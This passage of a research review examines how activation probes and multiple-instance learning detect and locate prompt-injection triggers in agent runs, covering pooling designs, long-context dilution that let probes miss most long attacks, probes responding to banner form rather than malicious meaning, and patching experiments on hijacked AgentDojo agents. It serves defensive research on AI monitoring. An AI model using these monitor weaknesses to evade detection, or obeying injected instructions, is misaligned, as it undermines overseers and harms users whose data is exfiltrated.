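| Method | Weights apply to | AUROC for bags | AUROC for instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | Features | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Loss-Attention | Features | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| SA-AbMILP | Features | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| TransMIL | Features | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Additive MIL | Features | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Conjunctive MIL | Scores | 0.95 | 0.95 |

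TransMIL, a transformer-based network, was the best of the six methods at classifying bags but the worst at classifying instances, where it did only slightly better than guessing. Choosing a method by its bag score would therefore have meant using the one that was worst at locating the relevant instances.

The near-perfect match for conjunctive pooling deserves some caution. Its macro-F1, which averages over the classes and depends on where the cut-offs fall, dropped from 0.79 for bags to 0.64 for instances. Conjunctive pooling also keeps the loophole Wang and colleagues found, where a low weight hides a wrong high score in a negative bag. A theorem about pooling can't resolve the payroll footer example, where the data support two answers equally well.

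Another of their results, which matters more for language models, is that the guarantee fails even for conjunctive pooling if an instance's features include its position or come from a recurrent network that has read the neighbouring instances. They checked this on artificial web-traffic series, using a ranking score that reaches 1 when the true positions come first. The score was 0.68 without positional information. It rose to 0.73 when they supplied positions only to the attention weights and fell to 0.64 when they supplied them only to the predictions. With a recurrent network, the corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.52.

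A language model's hidden state violates the guarantee's condition because it encodes a token together with the text before it. The guarantee therefore does not cover a probe on hidden states, however the probe pools them. Running each email through the model separately would restore the condition, but the resulting hidden states would contain no information about whether the agent was going to obey. The web-traffic results suggest a compromise: compute the scores from separately encoded emails and let only the weights depend on the full context.

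### Checks against known locations

Labeling only the whole works very well in the easiest cases. *milearn* (2025), a software package for multiple-instance learning, includes a test on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag is positive if it contains a chosen digit. Its model classified 96% of bags correctly and identified the key digit with 99% accuracy. Nothing in this task resembles a footer, because each image is separate and the digits that don't matter presumably appear in both kinds of bag.

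Pathology is a harder test. A tissue slide can be cut into a great many patches, but the training label describes only the slide as a whole. In some data sets, experts have outlined the diseased regions, so researchers can check a model's patch-level results against those outlines. *SGPMIL* (2025) compares eight methods this way on CAMELYON16 (lymph-node slides) and BRACS (breast-tissue slides).

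| Method | Patch AUROC, CAMELYON16 | Patch AUROC, BRACS |
|---|---|---|
| ABMIL (attention pooling) | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| CLAM | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| TransMIL | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| SGPMIL | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The other four methods scored between 0.67 and 0.95 on CAMELYON16 and between 0.53 and 0.83 on BRACS. Slide labels can therefore lead a model to the tumour, but attention pooling found it reliably in one collection and performed at about chance in the other, and the labels on a new collection would not show in advance which result to expect. TransMIL was nearly useless in the digit experiments but second best on BRACS, so the ranking from those experiments did not hold there. Jang and Kwon show in theory which designs have a guarantee, but a design without one may still work on particular data.

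Even with the good figures, finding the trigger in a large bag can take a fair amount of searching. An AUROC of 0.91 means that a random harmless part outranks a random positive one 9% of the time. If that held within an agent run with 300 tool outputs and a single trigger, about 27 harmless outputs would rank above the trigger on average. With an AUROC of 0.98, about six would. In the six-email inbox, the trigger would usually rank first or second with an AUROC of 0.91.

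Video researchers use the same scheme to find events in time. They cut an untrimmed recording into snippets, train on a label for the whole recording and read the location off the snippet scores. *WS-IMUBench* (2026) applies methods of this type from audio, images and video to motion-sensor data, and notes that the way of forming bags and combining scores transfers but the input features have to change. This is an obstacle for language models because the hidden state at the end of an inbox run can hold traces of all six emails, whereas a video snippet shows only its own few seconds.

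### When the last part contains all the others

Jia, Fang and colleagues ran into this obstacle with mathematical reasoning. They trained a model to find the first wrong step in a written solution, using only whether the final answer was correct as the label. Once a solution contains an error, it is hard to say whether the later steps are "correct", so they used prefixes as instances, each consisting of the question and the first $t$ steps. A prefix is positive if it contains an error. The label of the whole solution is the maximum of its prefixes' labels, as the standard assumption requires.

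The last prefix is the whole solution, so a model can fit every label by scoring that prefix alone. With max pooling, the model quickly learned to do this, giving meaningful scores only at the final step and a trivial value at every earlier step. More varied data would not necessarily have prevented this, because the last prefix of a wrong solution really is positive, and one true positive is enough to fit a bag's label.

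Their remedy is a softer maximum. If $p_1, \dots, p_T$ are the predicted error probabilities for the prefixes, the score for the solution is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t \quad \text{with} \quad w_t \propto \exp(p_t/\alpha),$$

where the weights are scaled to sum to one. The temperature $\alpha$ moves the score between the maximum (near zero) and the mean (very large). For the six email scores in the earlier pooling table, it gives 0.84 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.32 at $\alpha = 1$.

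In a ten-step solution with the first error at step six and $\alpha = 1$, a model that gives 1 to the last prefix and 0 to the others gets a pooled score of 0.23. If it gives 1 to all five erroneous prefixes, the score is 0.73. Training therefore tends to push the high scores back towards the first error. But a ten-step solution that only goes wrong in its last step can't score above 0.23 without false alarms on correct prefixes. A smaller $\alpha$ eases that problem but weakens the push towards the first error, and the proof of the guarantee requires a small $\alpha$.

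For the main experiment they used about 445,000 solutions, discarded the step labels and trained all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter language model. They evaluated it on ProcessBench, where people have marked the first error in each solution. The score, an F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the model names the exact first wrong step in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a correct one. The model averaged 40.2, against 38.1 for the best rival that also learned from outcomes. With a three-billion-parameter model the gap was wider, 37.6 to 30.9. Scores fell steeply with difficulty, from 65.7 on grade-school problems to 19.9 on the hardest set.

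Jia, Fang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they compared pooling functions on a cleaner data set. They took 30,000 solutions with human step labels, reduced each solution's labels to "contains an error" or "contains none", and trained a smaller model with each function. The model trained with their soft maximum at $\alpha = 0.2$ did best and came close to one trained on all the step labels. So a language model can learn to locate an error almost as well from labels on the whole as from labels on the parts, at least when the labels are accurate and balanced and the bags are small. Most of these solutions had fewer than a few dozen steps, and Jia, Fang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with hundreds.

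The method did need some location labels. The temperature for the main experiment was chosen by its F1 on one of the four ProcessBench subsets, because held-out outcome labels could not have shown which temperature located errors best. An investigator training a trigger locator would face the same problem and would need at least a few runs with a known trigger.

A probe on the hidden states of an agent could collapse onto the last token in the same way. If the same fix worked, the position to look for would be where the score first rises, since every later token may also hold a trace of the trigger. But the fix may not work here, because a mathematical error is already present when its step ends, while the agent may not yet have decided to forward anything when the fourth email ends.

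### Detectors that select tokens

The best-known use of multiple-instance learning on hidden states is the detector of false answers by Niu and colleagues, called HaMI. As described earlier, it scores every token of an answer and averages the top $k$ scores. Its loss takes a false answer and a correct one together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIL}} = 1 - \Big\|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k^+} f(h_i)\Big\|_2 + \Big\|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k^-} f(h_i)\Big\|_2.$$

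Because each average is a single number, the double bars amount to an absolute value. If the top tokens average 0.8 in the false answer and 0.3 in the correct one, the loss is $1 - 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5$. Training lowers the loss by raising the first average and lowering the second, which is always taken over the correct answer's most suspicious tokens. The smoothness penalty adds 0.64 for a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 between neighbouring tokens. That is more than the whole main loss in this example, so the penalty discourages the detector from singling out one token.

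HaMI detects false answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90 across four question sets and three language models. These figures include a boost from checking whether the model answers consistently when asked repeatedly. Without it, the range was 0.77 to 0.88. But Niu and colleagues did not compare the tokens HaMI selected with the true locations of the errors. They show the selection for one example, in which the top tokens match the words that state the answer.

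Their detection results can't replace that comparison. In the four settings where they reported it, a detector that always used the last token came within 0.7 to 3.0 points of the one with selected tokens. The hidden state at the end of a short answer evidently contains most of the information needed for detection. The answers averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, for which $k$ is 2, so selecting tokens was also much easier than finding one line in a long context.

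Fujikawa and Sato replaced HaMI's token scores with feature-wise max pooling. Their detector beat the version of HaMI without the consistency check in all twelve combinations of model and question set. They attribute its advantage over averaging to features that are active on only a few tokens, because averaging dilutes both the values and the gradients of those features.

Another test used long answers (median about 740 tokens) whose named entities an earlier project had checked by web search. For answers by the smaller of two models, the AUROC was 0.78 with max pooling, 0.76 with mean pooling, 0.71 with HaMI and at most 0.65 for probes that read a fixed position. For the larger model, max and mean pooling tied at 0.74 and HaMI reached 0.67. Combining evidence from many tokens clearly helps on long text, but HaMI was the weakest of the three pooling methods, even though it is the only one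 that learns by scoring and selecting tokens.

Fujikawa and Sato could have used the entity labels to check locations, but they merged them into one label per answer, calling an answer false if at least 10% of its checked entities lacked support. They list locating errors at the token level as future work. Both studies therefore measured only detection.

### Agent runs

No published study appears to have checked whether a scorer trained on whole-run labels finds known triggers in agent runs. *PPGuide* (2026) uses a similar method in robotics. It trains an attention-based network on successful and failed robot trajectories, then uses the network to mark short chunks as relevant to success, relevant to failure or irrelevant. It then trains a second classifier on those marks to steer the robot. Better steering would be only indirect evidence that the marks were in the right places.

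*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* does check locations on language-model agents, but its method, SOAP, is not multiple-instance learning. SOAP learns only from failed runs, so it has no successful runs to show which steps are harmless. It relies on ordinary steps being far more common than faulty ones. It averages the hidden states within each step, finds the main directions in which these averages vary across many failed runs, and selects a band of those directions. A step gets a high score if it projects only weakly onto the band.

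Later steps often look worse than the mistake that caused them. For example, a wrong click may go unnoticed, while the error messages and retries that follow are easy to see. SOAP corrects for this by passing part of each step's score back to the earlier steps it attends to. On 126 runs of at most ten turns, the correction raised the share of exactly located errors from 39.2% to 47.6%. On 58 runs that averaged 52 turns, the share rose only from 33.3% to 34.5%.

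SOAP computes its directions without step labels, but it uses step labels to choose the band and other settings, on a validation set of a fifth of the runs. That is only about 25 of the short runs, yet labels on so few runs can evidently make the difference between a useful locator and a poor one. On the short runs, the chosen band located 39.2% of errors before the correction, while the strongest directions, the weakest directions, a random set and all directions together each located between 6% and 13%. On the longer runs, the strongest directions did as well as the chosen band.

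For comparison, *DeFA* (2026) has a language model trace the dependencies between steps, using nearly nine model calls per run. It located 52.7% of errors on the same benchmark, though on a different split. Both approaches do poorly on long runs, and *DeFA*'s accuracy fell to 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps.

Both also look for the agent's own decisive mistake, whereas the trigger is something the agent read before making it.

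## How do attention-pooling probes handle long contexts?

The inbox run has 1,200 tokens, but an agent working through a code repository can read several hundred thousand. A planted line of 40 tokens is then a tiny share of the tokens a probe has to pool. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that ran to around a million tokens. Their attention-pooling probe missed 10% of the attacks in short prompts and 88% of those in long ones.

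### From hidden states to one score

An attention-pooling probe computes its score as follows.

1. The probe takes the hidden state of every token from one layer of the language model, and a small network may compress each into a shorter vector $y_j$. (The Gemini probes read a layer halfway through the model.)
2. A learned query vector $q$ gives each token a relevance score, $s_j = q \cdot y_j$.
3. A softmax turns the relevance scores into weights that sum to one, $a_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_i e^{s_i}$.
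4. A learned value vector $v$ gives each token a second number, $u_j = v \cdot y_j$, which is high if the token suggests that the text is unsafe.
5. The probe averages the values using the weights, $f = \sum_j a_j u_j$. A squashing function turns $f$, plus a learned constant, into a probability.

Training adjusts the query, the value vector and the small network until the probabilities fit the labels on whole texts.

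One query can only pick out one kind of token, so many versions have several heads, each with its own query and value vectors. Kramár and colleagues add up the heads' outputs:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q_h \cdot y_j)\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q_h \cdot y_j)}.$$

One head might give more weight to commands while another gives more to outside addresses. In EleutherAI's 2025 blog post *attention probes*, probes with eight heads mostly classified texts better than mean-pooling probes did, while single-head probes had mixed results. The weights also spread over more tokens as the number of heads grew. Those probes start training with every query set to zero, which gives all tokens the same relevance score, so they begin roughly as mean-pooling probes and have to learn which tokens to weight more heavily.

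Attention inside a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, which gets expensive in long texts. The probe has one fixed query per head, so its cost grows only in proportion to the length. Kramár and colleagues also show that each head can update its output as new tokens arrive, without storing the old ones:

$$f_{n+1} = f_n + a_{n+1}\,(u_{n+1} - f_n),$$

where $a_{n+1}$ is the new token's weight among all the tokens so far. This weight tends to shrink as the text gets longer, so the same planted line moves the score less at token 100,000 than at token 1,000.

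### How length dilutes the weights

Suppose one token in the planted line has a relevance score 8 above that of every other token. Since $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$, the softmax gives it as much weight as 2,981 other tokens combined. Among 1,000 other tokens, its weight is $2{,}981/3{,}981 \approx 0.75$. Among 100,000, it is $2{,}981/102{,}981 \approx 0.03$. If this token has a value of 10 and the others have a value of −2, the longer context lowers the probe's score from 7.0 to −1.7, even though the planted line is unchanged. With no bias term, the probability of "unsafe" falls from 99.9% to 16%.

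To hold a weight of $c$ among $n$ background tokens, a token needs a lead of

$$\Delta = \ln n + \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

For a token to receive a weight of 0.75 when all the others score equally, its relevance score must exceed theirs by 8.0 among 1,000 tokens and by 12.6 among 100,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if relevance scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The paper's small test network learned to attend sharply to the largest item in a set, but only for set sizes used in training. A probe trained on short prompts has the same limitation, because a lead of 8 already fits its labels and nothing in training raises the lead towards 12.6.

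Dilution is less severe when more tokens stand out. If all 40 tokens of the planted line had a lead of 8, together they would hold 54% of the weight among 100,000 others. But a real background isn't uniform, and harmless text that looks relevant also takes weight away from the planted line.

Changing the softmax itself can reduce this dilution. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes language models' failure to retrieve documents from very large collections to the dilution, and studies a rule that multiplies the relevance scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the collection's size. If we apply such a rule to the example, with the factor set to 1 at 1,000 tokens, the lead of 8 becomes 13.3 at 100,000 tokens and the weight is 0.86. Sparse alternatives to softmax give a weight of exactly zero to any token far enough behind the leaders. With one common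 setting, a single leading token needs a lead of only 2 to receive all the weight, at any context length. Both changes were designed for attention inside language models, and I wouldn't assume they work in probes without testing them there.

### Taking the maximum instead

Kramár and colleagues changed the pooling in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and also used short prompts to set each probe's alarm threshold. To make long attacks, they added code from software repositories to a harmful request, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

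MultiMax, their first replacement, drops the weights and takes each head's highest value:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

Harmless text can't lower a maximum, so the planted line counts in full at any length. But harmless text can raise it. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others. A harmless context of 1,000 tokens then causes a false alarm 1% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens does so with probability

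$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Real rates should be lower because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to coincide. Even so, MultiMax flagged 8% of the harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

Their second replacement is a compromise, the max of rolling means. It slides a window of ten tokens along the text, computes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest result:

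$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j u_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

This formula is for one head. Each token now shares weight with nine neighbours instead of 100,000. If a single harmless token has a stray value of 10 and its neighbours have −2, equal weights give the window an average of −0.8, which raises no alarm. A planted line whose 40 tokens each have a value of 3 gives a window average of 3. But the protection against stray tokens depends on fairly even weights. If the stray token also has a relevance score 8 above its neighbours, it gets nearly all the weight in its window, and the probe still raises a false alarm.

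| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% |
| Attention pooling | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Max of rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% |

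The attention probe's misses are consistent with dilution, but they don't show how much of the signal was lost. The probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, so a lower threshold for those prompts might have caught some of the attacks it missed. Similarly, a higher threshold might have improved MultiMax's results.

Attention pooling did very well once the training data included long prompts, so the design can work on long contexts. Kramár and colleagues avoided training on long prompts because it made training 22 times as expensive. Plain attention pooling was also among the best designs on twelve ordinary classification tasks where the training and test texts came from the same source, with a median AUROC of 0.975 against 0.969 for its MultiMax variants. The problem arises when the texts used in training differ in length from those the probe is later used on. Someone training on labelled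 agent runs can reduce this mismatch by including long runs, if enough of them have labels.

An automated search over about 2,500 probe designs, which started from an attention probe, also arrived at designs built around a maximum. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. (The search used results on some long prompts as feedback, so it had more help than the other designs.)

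Even with better pooling, the rolling-means probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, uses a similar kind of smoothing. It trains a linear probe to make a prediction at every token, using one label for the whole exchange between a user and a model. During training, it averages the scores over a sliding window so that one stray token can't cause an entire exchange to be classified as harmful. Its loss also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the prediction, so the probe can classify the opening of an exchange as harmless even if the exchange later turns harmful. The paper reports that both changes were crucial to performance.

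### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Probes take little extra compute because the hidden states already exist. A language model that rereads the whole context takes far more, so Kramár and colleagues use one only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Their cascade accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

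The best cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that the best cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash in the main text, but about 3% in an appendix. At those rates, the language model would read between 300 and 800 of 10,000 inbox runs.

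A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe confidently classifies as safe. If the cascade had used the plain attention probe, diluted scores could have put many long attacks below the lower threshold, and those attacks would never have reached Flash. The second stage can also miss long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of them.

### Where the evidence sits

In shorter texts, the ranking of pooling methods depends largely on how the evidence is spread through the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice, and compared six pooling methods on texts of at most 4,000 tokens. Attention pooling, mean pooling and a softmax over the tokens' own scores did best. Attention pooling had a small lead,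 but the softmax version was slightly ahead on the final test sets. Probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, which favours methods that use them all. Using only the maximum token score worked nearly as well on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words revealed the stakes. The researchers also found dilution on a small scale, with a harmful request scoring lower when it followed a harmless request for a travel itinerary.

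These probes would be less reliable as alarms than their AUROC suggests. Their mean AUROC on the test sets was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared pooling methods for different behaviours in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes conversations from a new source, mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.77, attention pooling 0.76 and the last token 0.69. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the last token did best, at 0.88, and mean pooling did worst. The sycophantic and honest replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final answer, so averaging diluted the few tokens that mattered. Attention pooling was competitive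 on both behaviours because it could learn to weight many tokens or only a few.

Reasoning models can make contexts even longer by writing long chains of thought before they answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the average AUROC was 92.5% with max pooling, 91.3% with mean pooling and 72.0% with the last token. Like Fujikawa and Sato, they applied max pooling to each feature separately.

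The one-point gap between max and mean pooling is an average over large differences in both directions. Max pooling did better in 18 of the 28 combinations. It led by 13 points in one, but trailed by about nine with two Gemma models and templated training data. Probes on the last token averaged 53% when trained on responses placed in a template and 86% when trained on the models' own reasoning and answers. Pooling still did better in every combination.

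For monitoring during a run, Chrabąszcz and colleagues prefer a running maximum, which keeps the highest value of each feature so far. Last-token scores were too erratic to follow, jumping by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A running mean was smooth but, because of dilution, responded less and less as the text grew. With the running maximum, later text can still lower the score because the final layer can give a feature a negative weight.

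### When the evidence is rare

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), a single-head attention probe was consistently worse than a mean-pooling probe at detecting unsafe responses, often by a wide margin. To make the probes portable between language models, the paper replaced each token's hidden state with its angular distances to the hidden states of 600 reference examples.

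They suspect that the scarcity of unsafe examples was part of the reason. An attention probe has to learn which tokens to weight as well as what those tokens mean, and it can learn the weighting for unsafe text only from unsafe examples. When there are few of them, the query gets little training signal. Giving the unsafe class more influence in training helped the attention probe substantially, though it did not help mean pooling overall. Attention pooling still performed worse, and the gap was widest for long responses on one data set and for middle-length responses on the other.

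The gradient of the softmax makes the explanation plausible. A small change in token $j$'s relevance score changes the output by

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(u_j - f).$$

Suppose all the attention weights start out equal, and one token has a value of 10 while the rest have −2. The gradient of the pooled score with respect to that token's attention score is then about 0.57 in a 20-token answer and 0.01 in the 1,200-token inbox run. Each long unsafe example therefore shifts the probe's attention only weakly towards the right token, and safe examples don't shift it towards that token at all.

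Rare evidence can't be the whole explanation. With ordinary hidden states, Bakker and Louizos found that attention pooling performed nearly as well as mean pooling on the same task, so the failure was specific to combining attention with distance features. They don't identify the cause. Their experiment used only 600 training prompts per data set, and McKenzie and colleagues likewise found mean pooling strongest with little training data. Bakker and Louizos also used only one attention head, and in EleutherAI's tests it was the single-head probes that had mixed results.

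The studies differ in how much of the text carries evidence, how the training lengths compare with the test lengths, and how many positive examples there are. A long agent run with one planted line is hard on all three counts because the evidence is a tiny part of the text, labelled runs of that length may be scarce, and successful attacks on strong models are rare. The Gemini results support taking the maximum across short windows for the first two problems, but pooling alone can't supply the missing positive examples.

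### Detection scores say little about location

All these results measure whether a probe classifies whole texts correctly. Kramár and colleagues knew where they had inserted each harmful request, so they could have checked whether the highest-scoring window fell inside it, but they report only error rates. A probe can classify a text correctly without locating the harmful request. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged every long attack but also 82% of harmless long prompts, so the surrounding code alone would probably have triggered it in many of the attacks.

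McKenzie and colleagues showed the weights and values of individual tokens in two examples but did not score them against a known answer. Bajwa and Poesio came closest to checking whether a probe locates the evidence. In one sycophantic reply, their attention probe put 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeated the user's false answer, which is where the evidence was. They did not measure how often this happened across the data set.

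## Does the position a probe weights most show where the trigger is?

The position a probe weights most does not reliably show where the trigger is. An attention-pooling probe learns to weight whichever tokens make the label easiest to predict, and those may come well after the trigger. In the inbox run, the planted line occupies tokens 721 to 760 of 1,200. Suppose the probe puts most of its weight on the greeting that opens the fifth email, because the hidden states there contain a clear trace of the planted instruction. The probe would classify the run correctly, but an investigator who followed its weights would look in the fifth email instead of the earlier one that contains the planted line.

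This can happen because every layer of a language model copies information between tokens. For one attention head, and leaving out normalisation and the part of the layer that works on each token separately, the update is

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W h_j^{(l)},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $W$ is a learned matrix. After one layer, the greeting's hidden state can contain something from the planted line. After thirty, it can also contain information that travelled through the tokens in between.

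A single later token can hold much of an instruction's content. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state of an instruction's last token, always a punctuation mark, and inserted it into a run with a question but no instruction. At certain layers, this moved the right answer up the model's ranking. A probe might therefore peak on the full stop at token 760, which would still be a good location, but the same copying can also carry information about the instruction to tokens beyond its line. The effect was largest when they inserted the states of two layers together, and it exceeded the sum of the two separate effects, so a test that examines one layer at a time can understate how much a token matters.

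### What causal attention guarantees

The sum in the update runs only over tokens up to $i$, because these models process tokens from left to right. If two contexts share their first 720 tokens, the hidden states of those tokens are the same in both at every layer, and so any score computed from one of those states alone is also the same. The trigger therefore cannot change the hidden states or scores of the tokens before it.

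A change in the score shows only the latest position the trigger could have. If the trigger first changes the score at token 900, it must be in the first 900 tokens. That rules out the sixth email and half of the fifth, but leaves the first four and a half to search. The investigator also has to know that the trigger caused the change, since a harmless phrase in the second email can raise the score earlier. Rerunning the model without the planted line would show whether that line was the cause, but this requires already knowing where the line is.

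The guarantee also fails for attention weights, because a softmax divides each weight by a total over the whole context. Suppose the second email has a weight of 0.60 after three emails, and a fourth adds as much to the total as the first three combined. The second email's weight drops to 0.30, even though its hidden states haven't changed. Anyone relying on the guarantee should read the relevance scores or values of single tokens, before the softmax.

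### Which turn, but not which text

The strongest evidence that hidden states register injections is at the level of turns and comes from the August 2026 study by Dong and colleagues. They combined AgentDojo's four workplaces with four system prompts and six attacks, which gave 92 usable settings. They trained linear probes on eight settings and tested them on 16 others in which the workplace, system prompt and attack were all new. In each of the eight models, the probe on the best layer reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. Untrained probes with random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59.

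Dong and colleagues also compared six token positions in two of the models. For Qwen3-8B, the best layer scored 0.973 to 0.980 at four positions around the start of the assistant's turn, 0.935 after the model's reasoning and 0.794 after it had written a tool call. For Qwen3.5-9B, the scores fell similarly, from 0.925–0.944 to 0.837 and then 0.712. None of the six positions was inside a tool output, so the comparison doesn't show whether the signal is weaker or stronger on the injected text.

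A probe like this can still roughly locate a trigger if the agent reads one item at a time. Because the exposure label covers only the latest tool result, an ideal probe would fire after the fourth email in the inbox run and stop after the fifth. If the agent had fetched all six emails in one call, the probe would give a single score for all 1,200 tokens.

Applying the same probe throughout the text of the emails may not help. In Qwen3.5-9B, probes trained at one position near the start of the assistant's turn varied in how well they worked even at neighbouring positions. Scores computed inside an email would therefore need separate validation.

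### What the probe responds to

A probe can also respond to something that merely accompanies injected text. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (June 2026) tested this on an agent that browses the web from screenshots. They used 80 recorded runs, 20 of them for testing, and added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each run. A linear probe on the hidden states separated steps with the banner from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998.

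They then replaced the banner's text and kept its position, size, font and colour, without retraining the probe.

| Content of the replacement banner | AUROC, replacement against clean steps | AUROC, malicious against replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| A harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish the malicious instruction from gibberish. It evidently responded mostly to a banner with text on it, whatever the text meant.

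Meaning may still have affected the scores. In 18 of the 20 test runs, the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in the same place. But there were only five different harmless instructions, and the scrambled text kept the punctuation and capitalisation of the attacks. With 20 test runs, the interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647.

Results were worse for attacks planted in text. The probe reached 0.705 when the injection was in the page's underlying structure and 0.771 when it was in a tool result. A classifier given only four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000 on both, because every injection made the prompt longer. When Li and colleagues compared each malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe's AUROC was about 0.36 in both places, meaning it tended to rank the harmless text higher.

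In the screenshots, a probe that responded to any banner would still have given the most weight to the attack, because the banner and the attack were in the same place. Almost every email in an inbox has footers, notices and requests, so the same probe could give the most weight to any of these instead of the attack.

Dong and colleagues reply that the problem comes from small training sets. When they trained the Qwen3-8B probe on more data, the gap between its training and held-out AUROC narrowed. The held-out AUROC was already 0.909 with 256 examples. With the largest training set, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.965 on runs from two other benchmarks.

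This is good evidence against shortcuts peculiar to the training settings. But as with the payroll footer, a shortcut that the training and test runs share, such as a sentence in every injection that addresses the agent, would leave no gap between them. Harmless inserted instructions would test for that. When Dong and colleagues compared the probes' scores with 128 candidate explanations, the best match for Qwen3-8B was that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond. Ordinary emails also contain such directives, so the test seems worthwhile.

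*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that hidden states encode more than surface form. In a controlled experiment, the researchers placed the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", either in a request to carry it out or in a note to be summarised, with and without quotation marks. In the hardest test, they reversed the association between quotation marks and the command's role after training. Probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. The prompts were short and constructed, so the result does not show that probes trained on agent runs learn the same distinction.

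### Readable information and effective information

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the information a probe can read also changes what the agent does. They used patching, which means copying part of a hidden state from one run into another, letting the model continue, and seeing whether its output changes. They paired requests for the weather with requests for a calculation and copied the component of the hidden state along the probe-like "role" direction, which separates instructions from data.

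In Qwen-2.5-7B, copying this component at layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, although the role was already readable. At layers 18 to 22, the same edit changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs. Copying everything except this component changed only 4% to 7%. (Both requests in a pair came from the user. The result therefore shows that tool choice is sensitive to edits along this direction, but not that an unedited model uses the direction to decide.)

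A second experiment matters more for localization because it varies the position of the edit. Yu and colleagues used 96 AgentDojo runs per model and a direction that separates hijacked runs from runs in which the agent resisted. They reduced the hidden states' component along that direction at different tokens.

| Position | Probe AUROC, Qwen | Attack success after the edit, Qwen | Probe AUROC, Llama | Attack success after the edit, Llama |
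|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 84.4% | – | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 0.972 | 31.3% | 0.955 | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 0.842 | 28.1% | 0.835 | 30.2% |
| Random token | 0.504 | 83.3% | 0.502 | 82.3% |

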